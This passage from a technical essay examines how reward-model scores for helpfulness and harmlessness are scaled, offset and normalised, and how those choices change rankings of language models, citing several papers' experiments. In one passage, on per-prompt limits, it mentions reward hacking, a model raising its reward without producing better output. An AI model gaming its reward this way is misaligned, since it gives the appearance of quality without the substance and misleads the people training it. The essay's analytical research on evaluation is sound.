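When all models answer the same prompts, offsets shift every model's average by the same amount, so the differences between models and the dominance relations don't change. The ranking by hypervolume from a fixed reference point may change, however. In the earlier example, raising every score in A and B by 2 put A ahead of B. Offsets would raise all the averages by 2 if, for example, both reward models added 6 points to every response to a harmful prompt and subtracted 2 from every response to a harmless one, and there were equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

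Offsets are a bigger problem when researchers compare individual responses to different prompts, for example to find the worst 5% or the share below a safety threshold. In the same example, a response to a harmful prompt could be 7 points worse than a response to a harmless one and still have a higher score. A list of the lowest-scoring responses might then contain mostly responses to harmless prompts.

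The available evidence suggests that reward-model scores differ a lot between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses with human ratings for helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with an estimated share of about zero for the human ratings. On an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, the share was 45% to 65% for 18 reward models and judges, and 26% for the human ratings.

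Some of this variation is related to prompt length. On the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, every released model scored responses to the longer half lower on average than responses to the shorter half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the two halves.

They also ran a small test of what happens when language models answer different prompts. They randomly assigned each of five models to one of four groups of prompts and ranked the models by average score, repeating this 20 times. In 0 to 12 of the 20 trials, depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one based on all the prompts. The result supports having every model answer the same prompts, although a smaller and different sample of prompts could have changed some rankings even without offsets.

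### Are the offsets just noise?

The main experiments in *Poolwise* suggest that the offsets are not arbitrary, even though the loss does not determine them. The experiments cover a different task, which is filtering a large pool of responses to many prompts, for instance to select training data. The researchers keep the 30% of responses that a reward model scores highest and use human ratings to measure their quality. They also measure how often the reward model correctly orders two responses to the same prompt. An offset cannot affect this second measure, but it can strongly affect which responses make the top 30%.

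In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models to predict human ratings rather than choices. For $n$ responses to one prompt, with scores $r_j$, human ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j=r_j-h_j$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

The first part concerns differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second concerns the prompt's average score, which pairwise training does not constrain. The researchers trained one version with both parts, one with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one with only the first part. All three started from the same base model and used the same data, settings and random seeds.

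They did this for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using four responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts. They also trained models on pairs of responses from HelpSteer2. On the scale of 0 to 4 that the human raters used, the results were:

| Training data and model size | Pair accuracy with correct averages | Pair accuracy without averages | Advantage of correct averages in selection |
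|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, 0.6 billion | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.095 |
| HelpSteer, 1.7 billion | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.118 |
| HelpSteer2 pairs, 1.7 billion | 68.1% | 65.0% | 0.060 |

In the first two rows, the model trained without averages was better at ordering responses to the same prompt but selected worse responses from the pool. In the third row it was worse at both, so the two skills do not always trade off. The versions with shuffled averages also selected worse responses than those with the correct ones, by 0.122, 0.111 and 0.078 points in the three rows. Omitting or shuffling the averages therefore loses useful information. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the HelpSteer2 pairs did worse still, at 0.180 points below the version with correct averages. However, it learned from choices instead of ratings, so the missing averages may not explain the whole gap.

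The second experiment used six existing reward models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, the researchers generated twelve further responses with two small language models, and subtracted the average score of these responses from the scores of the four original ones. This would be a natural way to remove an arbitrary offset. It leaves the order within each prompt unchanged, but it made the selection worse for all six reward models:

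| Reward model | Training data | Change in selected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | −0.066 |

Selecting responses by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, while random selection would give 2.83. For the model in the first row, the subtraction thus removed most of the benefit of using a reward model. It changed half of the selected responses, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Two commercial language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse after the subtraction, by 0.098 and 0.215 points.

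The same thing happened when the researchers selected responses by whether they followed precise instructions. On news summaries, the subtraction lowered the content scores of the selected responses for five of the six models and made almost no difference for ArmoRM.

Surprisingly, the models trained on pairs lost about as much as the others or more, even though their training loss does not reward the right score level for each prompt. One possible explanation is that the network learns general signs of a bad answer, such as ignoring the question, and lowers the score wherever they appear. A prompt that attracts many bad answers would then have a low average score because those answers are bad. The subtraction would remove this information along with any arbitrary offset.

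The raw scores were still far from ideal for selecting responses. Better choices of how many responses to keep from each prompt, without changing the order within prompts, could have yielded responses rated 0.36 to 0.48 points higher. Correcting the order as well would have added at most 0.055 points. These figures probably overstate the achievable gains, because only one person rated each response and the best possible selection favors responses that were mistakenly rated too high.

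*Poolwise* tests the selection of responses, not the comparison of model sets. When all models answer the same prompts, subtracting each prompt's reference score shifts every model's average by the same amount, so it does not change the result of a dominance check. The paper's results matter more for measures that use thresholds or the worst responses. Raw scores are unreliable for these measures, but removing every difference between prompts may also remove real differences in quality.

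### Why the unit changes in practice

Interpreting score differences as log-odds assumes that the judges' choices are accurate, that there are enough of them, and that training fits them exactly.

Noisy labels make the differences smaller. Sun and colleagues represent a judge's ability by a number $\beta$ and the true difference in quality by $\Delta$, so that the chance of a correct choice is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

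When $\beta=0$ the judge is guessing, and when $\beta$ is large the judge is almost always right. A reward model trained on these choices learns $\beta\Delta$, not $\Delta$, so judges with twice the $\beta$ produce score differences twice as large.

Careless mistakes have a less even effect. If 10% of all labels are reversed, a true lead of 1 point shrinks to 0.78 and a lead of 3 points shrinks to 1.83. No measured lead can exceed 2.2 points, because even a far better response loses 10% of the time. The noise compresses large differences more than small ones, so multiplying all scores by a constant cannot undo it.

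Another problem is that a typical response in a reward model's training data appears in just one comparison. A single choice cannot show whether 73% or 95% of judges would agree with it, so the reward model has to infer this from similar cases. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with public chatbot rankings, one of which compared 130 language models using 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

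A very flexible network may learn to score the preferred response higher in every training pair. It can then lower the loss further just by scaling up all its scores. A 1-point lead gives a loss of 0.31 per pair, a 2-point lead gives 0.13, and a 4-point lead gives 0.02. The size of the scores therefore depends largely on when the researchers stop training.

Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters or scores to prevent this kind of overfitting, instead shrinks the differences between scores. For example, if judges prefer one response 88% of the time, that corresponds to a lead of 2 points. But if the researchers add 0.05 times the squared difference in scores to the loss, the best fit is a lead of only 1.17 points.

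Two teams could train reward models on the same judgements and get scores in different units. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking by hypervolume, but careless labels compress the scores unevenly, which can change any of the rankings.

### When a point means different things on different prompts

The unit may also vary from prompt to prompt. In the preliminary notes *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) explains that a fuller version of the model would divide the difference in scores by a measure of how hard the responses are to judge. Standard training sets this measure to 1 for every response. Sun compares the result to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Luck plays a large part in poker, so even a much stronger player often loses, and poker players' ratings would be closer together for that reason alone.

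Reward models can have the same problem. If prompt $x$ is hard to judge, the score differences on it are too small, and if it is easy to judge, they are too large. Each prompt's scores are then stretched by some factor $k(x)$:

$$\text{fitted difference}=k(x)\times\text{true difference}.$$

Unlike an offset, this scale factor does not cancel when all models answer the same prompts. Suppose one model is truly better than another by 1 point on half of the prompts and worse by 2 points on the other half, so its average is half a point lower. If judges are three times as consistent on the first half, the fitted differences are 3 points in its favour and 2 points against it, which makes its average half a point higher. If the two models have the same harmlessness score, which one dominates the other also reverses.

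In a test of harmlessness, judges probably agree more about a plan for robbing a bank than about borderline tax advice, so the clearest cases would count for more in the average. This weighting comes from how easily judges agree, and no one chose it for its effect on the comparison. Some people might still want it, since a failure that everyone recognises may also be more serious.

### Equal agreement is not equal value

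On both the helpfulness and harmlessness scales, one extra point multiplies by 2.72 the odds that a response is preferred. The scores therefore share a unit of agreement between judges, but not a unit of how much a user gains or loses.

The unit of agreement also varies with the people who provided the labels. In the example with A and B, a user with equal weights prefers B, by 3.25 to 3. If the judges of helpfulness had been twice as discerning, all the helpfulness scores would double, even though the models' responses and the user's needs were the same. The user would then get 5.5 from A's helpful specialist and at most 5 from B, and so would appear to prefer A.

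Hypervolume avoids this problem, but every measure that adds the two goals needs a conversion rate that pairwise training cannot supply.

### Why the correct order is not enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate differences between scores, because its purpose is to help find better responses. If it ranks all responses correctly, one can always use it to pick the best of several, and any transformation of the scores that preserves their order would work equally well.

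This is right for picking the best response to a prompt but not for comparing average scores. Suppose that models P and Q each answer two prompts:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| P, with 6 lowered to 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

P has the higher average before the change, but Q does afterward. Q is still better on the first prompt and P on the second. The order of all four scores across both prompts also stays the same, so the change fully satisfies Sun and colleagues' condition. The change affects only how much better P's second response is, and the comparison of averages depends on that difference.

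The same numbers can also represent two possible responses, P and Q, to a single prompt, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the columns. A user who weights the two goals equally then prefers P before the change and Q after it. Ranking responses correctly on each goal separately therefore does not determine which one is best overall. A reward model can rank responses extremely well on its own goal and still measure trade-offs between goals poorly.

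### The dispute over averages in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval have debated for years whether they may average scores that do not form an interval scale. A common example is reciprocal rank, which gives a search a score of 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. The score therefore drops as much between first and second place as it does between second place and finding nothing relevant.

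Ferrante and colleagues regard averages of such scores as unsafe. They propose ranking all possible lists of results by score and replacing each score with its rank, which makes the steps between scores equal. When they tried this with several popular measures on standard test collections, it changed about 25% of the decisions on whether two systems differed significantly. The choice of scale clearly matters in practice, but the changes don't prove that the new results are better.

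Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, objects that the steps do not have to be equal, as long as there is a reason outside the data for giving each outcome its number. His example is a university with four ranks of professor, who earn 700, 750, 850 and 1,000 dollars a week. The steps are uneven, but the average is meaningful because the university pays these amounts. If ten professors cost 8,250 dollars a week in total, their average pay is 825 dollars. Similarly, if research showed that users value a search at one cent when the first result is relevant and half a cent when only the second is, an average of reciprocal ranks would represent real value, and replacing these numbers with equally spaced ones would distort it. Moffat accepts that an average means little when researchers are free to choose any numbers.

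Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) maintain in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that equal spacing is part of the formal definition of an interval scale. They argue that a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not guarantee that arithmetic with those numbers corresponds to anything in the world. They also say that Moffat has confused the technical sense of "meaningful", which concerns whether a statement stays true under permissible changes, with the everyday sense.

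Moffat has a better argument about salaries than the reply, which denies that professors' salaries form an interval scale or that one can average them. A comparison of average pay comes out the same in dollars and in cents, and money forms a suitable scale even if a university uses only four amounts. For reward models, whose scores can take practically any value, the main and harder question is whether a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale, not whether the possible scores are equally spaced.

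By Ferrante and colleagues' standard, a higher average reward supports a claim about average quality only if equal score differences represent equal differences in quality. The Bradley–Terry formula does not show this, since it only relates score differences to how often judges agree on which response is better. Describing the same judgements with Thurstone's model or with win probabilities might put the averages in a different order.

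Moffat's standard leads to a more favourable answer for some purposes, because the log-odds of preference provide an outside reason for the size of each difference. Averaging log-odds is defensible if researchers want to know how strongly judges favour one model's responses over another's. To measure how much harm a model would cause, however, they need a reason to treat a fall from 3 to 1 as being as serious as a fall from 1 to −1, and pairwise choices do not provide one.

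The reply also contains an argument about search topics that applies to prompts. Some search measures depend on how many relevant documents exist for a topic. Ferrante and colleagues say these measures use a different scale for each topic, so averaging them over topics is like mixing length with mass. Moffat disagrees because he considers all the values points on the same number line. For reward models, the problem arises even by Moffat's standard. If prompts differ in how easy they are to judge, the reason for assigning one point on one prompt does not justify assigning one point on another.

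### Scorers with a meaningful zero

Researchers can give the zero a meaning by collecting more than comparisons. Safe RLHF, an alignment method from 2023, uses a separate "cost model" to score harm. Its human judges choose the more harmful of two responses, and they also label each response as safe or unsafe. Write $C(x,a)$ for the cost of response $a$, where higher means more harmful, and let $z_a$ be 1 if the judges labelled it unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. When $a$ is the more harmful of the two responses, the loss is

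$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,a)-C(x,b)\big)-\log\sigma\big(z_aC(x,a)\big)-\log\sigma\big(z_bC(x,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Adding the same offset to all the costs for a prompt now changes the loss. If a safe response has a cost of −1, its own term is 0.31. Adding 2 to all the costs for that prompt would move this response's cost to 1, on the unsafe side, and raise its term to 1.31. Zero therefore represents the boundary between safe and unsafe on every prompt, to the extent that the judges applied the labels consistently.

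Reversing the sign of the cost gives a harmlessness score on which zero makes sense as a reference point or safety threshold. In the example with A and B, the helpful specialist in A averages 1 on harmlessness overall but −2 on harmful prompts. If these scores came from a cost model of this kind, the −2 would suggest that many of the specialist's answers to harmful prompts are unsafe, which the overall average of 1 would hide. If they came from an ordinary reward model, the −2 might only reflect an offset.

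The safety labels do not solve the other problems. They do not determine how many points of helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth, and there is no equally obvious boundary between helpful and unhelpful answers. They also require differences in cost to match how often judges agree in comparisons and the cost itself to match how often judges would call a response unsafe, but one unit may not suit both.

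Training on ratings, as in the *Poolwise* experiments, is another way to fix the level of the scores, because a prediction that is one point too high for every response to a prompt increases the loss. But the ratings may be ordinal. Raters who give scores from 0 to 4 may not consider going from 0 to 1 as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4.

### Scores with fixed limits

Bradley–Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, so there is no natural worst score for hypervolume or best score for R2. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), they also provide no trustworthy threshold for separating good responses from bad ones. In *Poolwise*, for example, for five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 responses.

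*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes an alternative reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a limited scale. The model predicts a preference by calculating how likely one response is to have a higher rating than the other. But limiting the scale does not by itself give the ratings a meaning. On a scale from 1 to 9, ratings of 3 and 2 predict the same preference as ratings of 9 and 8, so we still cannot tell from pairwise choices whether both responses are good or both are bad.

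To address this, the researchers labeled some of the training data "good", "normal" or "bad", and trained the reward model to score each response in the matching part of the scale. The labels hardly affected how well it ranked responses. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.9% accuracy on four benchmarks with the labels and 74.2% without them. This suggests that researchers can anchor the scores without losing much accuracy, though they have to collect the extra labels.

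Scores on a limited scale can also cluster at the top, as they did with Lu and Jiang's toxicity classifier. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to rate the HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5, the most probable rating was 5 for 55% to 77% of the responses.

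## Putting two reward models on a common scale

Most measures other than hypervolume need a common unit for helpfulness and harmlessness, which pairwise training does not provide. Researchers therefore often rescale the scores first, and the choice of method can determine the result. For example, if rescaling makes a point of helpfulness count $k$ times as much as a point of harmlessness, a user with equal weights prefers B to A only when $k$ is between 3/4 and 4/3.

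### Rescaling averages and transforming responses

The simplest methods subtract a constant from every score and divide the result by a second, positive constant. Rescaling each response's score gives the same model average as rescaling the average directly. The dominance relations stay the same, and so does the ranking by hypervolume if the reference point is rescaled the same way. The only change is in how much a point of helpfulness counts relative to a point of harmlessness.

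A nonlinear function applied to the averages also preserves dominance if it is strictly increasing, but it can change the ranking by hypervolume. Tu and colleagues compared several optimisation algorithms on more than one such scale. Each algorithm's performance changed with the scale, though their own remained among the strongest. A lead is therefore more convincing if it holds on several reasonable scales.

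Applying a nonlinear formula to each response's score before averaging can even change which model dominates. Suppose the scores of the earlier models P (0 and 6 on two prompts) and Q (2 and 3) measure helpfulness, and both models are equally harmless. P dominates on the raw scores, which average 3 for P and 2.5 for Q. If researchers replace each score $s$ with $\log\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, the averages become −0.35 for P and −0.09 for Q, so Q dominates.

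The table lists the main options. Here $s$ is a score, $x$ is a prompt, and the other symbols are constants or reference scores that researchers have to choose or estimate.

| Method | New score | Preserves | Discards | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | $(s-L)/(U-L)$ | Relative sizes of gaps within a goal | Zero and unit | The limits $L$ and $U$ are known in advance |
| Standardising by a base model's mean and spread | $(s-m_0)/d_0$ | Relative sizes of gaps within a goal | Zero and unit | All methods start from the same model |
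| Dividing by a nominal maximum | $s/M$ | Relative sizes of gaps, and the zero | Unit | The scale has a real zero and maximum |
| Rank within a pool | Share of the pool that scores lower | Order | Sizes of gaps | Only the order is trustworthy |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(s-s_{\text{ref}}(x))$ | Order within a prompt, and the size of large shortfalls | Prompt offsets, and most differences far above the reference | Responses must be acceptable on both goals |
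| Win probability | $\sigma(s-s_{\text{base}}(x))$ | Order within a prompt | Prompt offsets, and most differences between large leads or large deficits | Readers need a number they can interpret |
| Calibration to human ratings | $f(s)$, fitted to the ratings | Order, if $f$ always rises | Zero, unit and possibly spacing | Ratings exist for similar responses |

### How a third model can decide between two others

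Min-max scaling maps the worst score on each goal to 0 and the best to 1. Researchers often take the worst and best scores from the models being compared, so adding a model can change these limits.

Take two models at (2, 5) and (3, 3), with helpfulness first. After scaling, they are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a user with equal weights scores each at 0.5. The table shows what happens to these two models when researchers add a third:

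| Third model | First model, scaled | Second model, scaled | Equal-weight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| (13, 4) | (0, 1) | (0.09, 0) | 0.50 and 0.05 |
| (2.5, −15) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.9) | 0.50 and 0.95 |

The first of the original two models beats the second when the added model is at (13, 4), but loses to it when the added model is at (2.5, −15), even though an added model at that point is worse than the second on both goals and no one would choose it.

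Adding a third model changes how much one point of helpfulness is worth in points of harmlessness. Before it is added, the range of helpfulness is 1 point and the range of harmlessness is 2, so one point of helpfulness is worth two of harmlessness. If the third model is very helpful, the helpfulness range grows to 11 points, and one point of helpfulness is worth only 0.18 points of harmlessness. If it is very harmful instead, the harmlessness range grows to 20 points, and one point of helpfulness is worth 20 of harmlessness.

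Researchers should therefore fix the limits before the comparison, as with the reference point for hypervolume, and keep them when they add a new method. Scores below 0 or above 1 are not a problem, and cutting them off at the limits would hide real differences.

Min-max scaling can also have an unintended effect on hypervolume when the reference point is (0, 0). If A and B are scaled together, A's hypervolume is 0 because each of its specialists has the worst score on one goal, while B's is 0.375. A reference point slightly below the worst scores, like the one Lee and colleagues use, avoids this.

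### Unequal ranges during training

The same problem arises when researchers combine rewards to train a model. MO-ODPO (2025) generates pairs of responses, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred, and trains on those labels. Without scaling, the reward that varies most decides the labels, as Lee and colleagues explain. If one response scores 0.5 points higher on helpfulness and the other scores 5 points higher on harmlessness, the first is preferred only when helpfulness has more than 91% of the weight. MO-ODPO therefore scales each reward to roughly 0 to 1, using limits known in advance.

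Scaling the rewards did not by itself produce a useful set of models. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO with this scaling, its fronts stayed collapsed, and more training barely widened them. They suspect that their base model was not steerable enough, since the original work reported a wide front with a larger model.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of methods such as Rewards-in-Context to training on imbalanced reward scores. It represents a user's preference as a direction in score space and trains on responses near the Pareto front in that direction. It still needs a common scale, because doubling all helpfulness scores turns the direction (1, 1) into (2, 1).

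### Nominal maxima in *APEX*

*APEX* uses fixed divisors when it computes hypervolume for image generators. It divides the human preference score by 26, described as a typical maximum; image quality by 5, the top of its defined range; and aesthetics by 10, a deliberately high limit. Text accuracy already runs from 0 to 1. Adding another method to the comparison does not change the divisors.

This scaling is harmless but unnecessary for comparing hypervolumes, because units do not affect those comparisons. APEX would have about 11 times the hypervolume of the model trained with fixed weights whatever the divisors were.

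The divisors would matter if someone added the scores for the goals together. The table compares two specialists by their average gain over the base model, with all four goals weighted equally. The first column uses the paper's divisors, and the second divides each gain by the largest gain any model in the comparison achieved on that goal.

| Model | Nominal maxima | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
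| Trained on text accuracy only | 0.087 | 0.31 |
| Trained on human preference only | 0.063 | 0.68 |

The order reverses because the models use very different shares of the nominal ranges. Text accuracy improved by up to 0.33 on its scale, but the largest gain in human preference was 1.81 out of 26, or 0.07. Dividing by a maximum far above the actual scores makes an objective look almost unimportant.

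Estimated maxima can also be wrong. During training, *APEX* gives more weight to objectives that are far from an upper bound. It sets this bound at 0.86 for image quality, but the finished model scored 0.88 (4.42 out of 5) on the test prompts.

### Standardising by a base model

Researchers use a base model to set a scale that does not depend on the competing methods. They score the base model's answers to the test prompts on each goal, then subtract its mean from every model's scores on that goal and divide by its standard deviation. A score of 1 means one standard deviation above the base model's mean.

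This makes one standard deviation of helpfulness count as much as one of harmlessness, which may weight the two poorly. If the base model refuses almost every harmful request, its harmlessness scores vary little, so a small further improvement looks large. In the running example, if the base model's standard deviation is 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, $k$ is 2, and a user with equal weights appears to prefer A.

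Prompt offsets inflate the standard deviation too. If differences between prompts account for a share $b$ of a scorer's variance, the overall standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1-b}$ times the standard deviation within a prompt. In the tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, $b$ ranged from 34% to 64%. If the helpfulness scorer were at the lower end and the harmlessness scorer at the upper end, with equal standard deviations within prompts, $k$ would be 1.35, just enough to put A ahead. Researchers can avoid this inflation by generating several responses to each prompt and using the standard deviation within prompts.

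During training, *APEX* standardises each reward separately across 24 images generated for the same prompt. Without this step, the scores for human preference, image quality and aesthetics stagnated, apparently because the more variable text score dominated the updates. This evidence comes from single training runs.

Dividing scores by a separate spread for each prompt is riskier for evaluation. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the spread of their scores is small, and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences. Because the divisor varies between prompts, it can also change which model has the higher average.

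### Ranks within a pool

Replacing scores with ranks removes any dependence on their units. Each response's new score is the share of a pool of responses that it outscores. Any increasing transformation of the original scores leaves the ranks unchanged, so it does not matter whether a classifier reports probabilities or log-odds. However, outscoring a response by a small margin counts as much as outscoring it by a large one.

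Lee and colleagues use a smoother version while training MAESTRO. For a batch of $n$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, response $j$ gets

$$\tilde r_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\sigma\big(\tau(r_j-r_i)\big).$$

When $\tau$ is very large, this is the ordinary rank. Lee and colleagues set $\tau=1$, so beating another response by 0.5 points counts as 0.62 and beating it by 4 points counts as 0.98. They use these scores only to decide which preference weights need more training, and they train the language model on the raw rewards.

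Replacing this statistic with min-max scaling made little difference to MAESTRO's fronts on BeaverTails, averaged over five random seeds. No value of $\tau$ tested between 0.5 and 5 was consistently best. Lee and colleagues conclude that the statistic does not explain MAESTRO's results and is useful because it does not require knowing each reward's range. Their experiment provides little evidence about evaluation, where ranks and min-max scaling could still order the same finished models differently.

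In an evaluation, a response's rank depends on the other responses in the pool, just as a min-max score depends on the limits. Adding many responses that score between two others widens the gap between those two responses' ranks. Using a fixed pool of responses from an older model solves this problem. Ranking the responses to each prompt separately also removes prompt offsets. MAESTRO's batches contain different prompts, so a response can rank highly because of its prompt.

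### Win probabilities

A reward model can also estimate how often judges would prefer a response over a baseline model's response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this probability is $\sigma(s-s_{\text{base}}(x))$, where $s$ and $s_{\text{base}}(x)$ are the rewards of the two responses. Any offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels, and helpfulness and harmlessness are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as a tie. A 70% preference rate is also easier to understand than an average reward of 2.4.

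The main drawback of the logistic function is saturation. The first point of a lead over the baseline adds 23 percentage points to the probability, but the fifth adds only about one. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the function turned 23 of 24 scores from a judge model into values close to 0 or 1. Differences between the models under test show most clearly when the baseline is about as good as they are.

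*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the joint domination rate, the share of responses that beat the baseline on every reward. It measures how often the same responses win on both goals, which two separate win probabilities do not show. It needs no exchange rate between rewards, because a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another. However, it ignores the size of the gains and gives no credit to a specialist that trades one goal for the other.

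Ba and colleagues applied the measure to image generators. One model, trained only on a human preference score, beat the baseline on 90.26% of prompts for that score and 52.45% for a second one. These figures imply that it beat the baseline on both scores for at least 42.7% of prompts, but the paper reports a joint rate of 36.15%. Unless the individual and joint rates treat ties differently, at least one of the figures is wrong.

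### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of a similar probability. They compare each response with a reference score for its prompt and interpret $\sigma(s-s_{\text{ref}}(x))$ as the probability that the response is good on that goal. Adding the logarithms for two goals gives

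$$\log\sigma(h-h_{\text{ref}})+\log\sigma(s-s_{\text{ref}})=\log\big[P(\text{helpful})\,P(\text{harmless})\big],$$

where $h$ and $s$ are now the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the response is good on both.

Suppose one response is 3 points above the reference on both goals, and another is 9 points above it on helpfulness but 3 below on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum. Under the transformation, the first has a 91% chance of being good on both goals and the second has a 5% chance. The transformation suits an assistant that must meet a standard on both goals, because great helpfulness cannot compensate for a clearly harmful answer.

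The relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness now depends on the response. For the response with 9 and −3, a small gain in harmlessness counts thousands of times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For the response with 3 and 3, the two gains count equally. Raising the harmlessness reference makes harmlessness count for more, so the choice of references also sets priorities. The references should be the same for all the methods compared.

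### When each prompt has its own limits

Some prompts allow higher scores than others. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the upper end of the reward distribution varied widely across prompts. They argue that a single reward target for all prompts encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without producing better images.

This explanation does not quite fit the criticised formula, which subtracts the weighted rewards from a constant $C$. Changing $C$ does not affect the direction or size of a training step, so it does not matter whether prompts share the same constant. The argument is stronger for methods that penalise the squared distance from a target, because an unreachable target then produces larger steps.

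Ba and colleagues' own method estimates a Pareto front for each prompt and moves the model's scores towards it. It pairs current scores with points on the front so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. The results include two simpler variants that also use limits for each prompt:

| Training method | Beats baseline on two most reliable rewards | Beats baseline on all four |
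|---|---|---|
| Shared target, best result from four weightings | 29.53% | 13.42% |
| Prompt limits, weighted sum | 29.84% | 13.66% |
| Prompt limits, separate target for each reward | 28.25% | 10.78% |
| Full method | 47.98% | 17.10% |

Prompt limits alone made almost no difference. The full method also removes unreliable reward models and updates its targets during training, so those steps and optimal transport probably explain most of the improvement. Human annotators preferred the full method's images to those of the weighted-sum variant 73% of the time. But squared distance depends on the units of each reward, so the method still needs a common scale.

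For evaluation, min-max scaling within each prompt would stretch every prompt's scores to the same range, even when all the responses are nearly the same. It would also remove differences between prompts, some of which are meaningful. *Poolwise* found that subtracting prompt means led to worse selections. Using the same limits for all prompts is usually safer.

### Calibration to human ratings

Calibration converts a reward model's scores into predicted human ratings. Researchers collect human ratings for a sample of responses, fit an increasing function from score to rating, and apply it to the scores of all the responses. If the function is linear, they can apply it to the average scores instead.

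The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is

$$\text{slope}=\rho\,\frac{\text{spread of ratings}}{\text{spread of scores}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose all the spreads equal 1, but the correlation is 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. A point of helpfulness then counts twice as much as a point of harmlessness only because its scorer is more accurate. This is sensible for predicting the rating of one response, since an unreliable score should have less influence. But random errors largely cancel in a model's average, so the fitted line can understate the differences between models. Fitting the line to the average scores and ratings of several models reduces this problem, though it requires many more ratings.

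Fan and colleagues tested a related correction on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model scores one by one. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and another a gain of 2, the first has ten times the influence, even if both have equal weight. On the PointRubric dataset, the average gain was 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

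They used the correct labels to rescale each criterion, so that responses that failed it averaged 0 and those that satisfied it averaged 1. They then checked how often the total score put a whole group of responses in the right order. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the results were:

| Type of score | PointRubric, before | After | RubricHub-6, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30% | 70.26% | 14.87% | 12.39% |
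| Yes or no | 31.41% | 30.70% | 2.30% | 3.01% |
| Probability | 74.58% | 71.70% | 13.45% | 12.57% |

Rescaling the criteria to have equal gains led to worse rankings in five of the six cases, because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. For example, suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and typical errors of 4, and another has a gain of 2 and typical errors of 2. After dividing by the gains, the errors are 0.2 and 1, so the less reliable criterion adds far more noise to the total.

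Unequal gains were still a problem. When the gains favoured the better of two responses, the raw scores ranked the pair correctly 99% of the time, compared with 86% when they favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore propose clipping extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. This raised the two raw-score results to 77.22% and 16.11%. On a separate test split with a larger judge, however, clipping did slightly worse than raw scores, at 81.00% against 81.57%. The clipping limits also come from the current group of responses, so adding a response can change them.

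The lesson only partly applies to comparisons of model sets, because averages over thousands of prompts contain much less random error than scores of single responses. But if a harmlessness scorer barely distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones, stretching its scale also magnifies its biases, which averaging does not remove.

### How much harm is worth how much help

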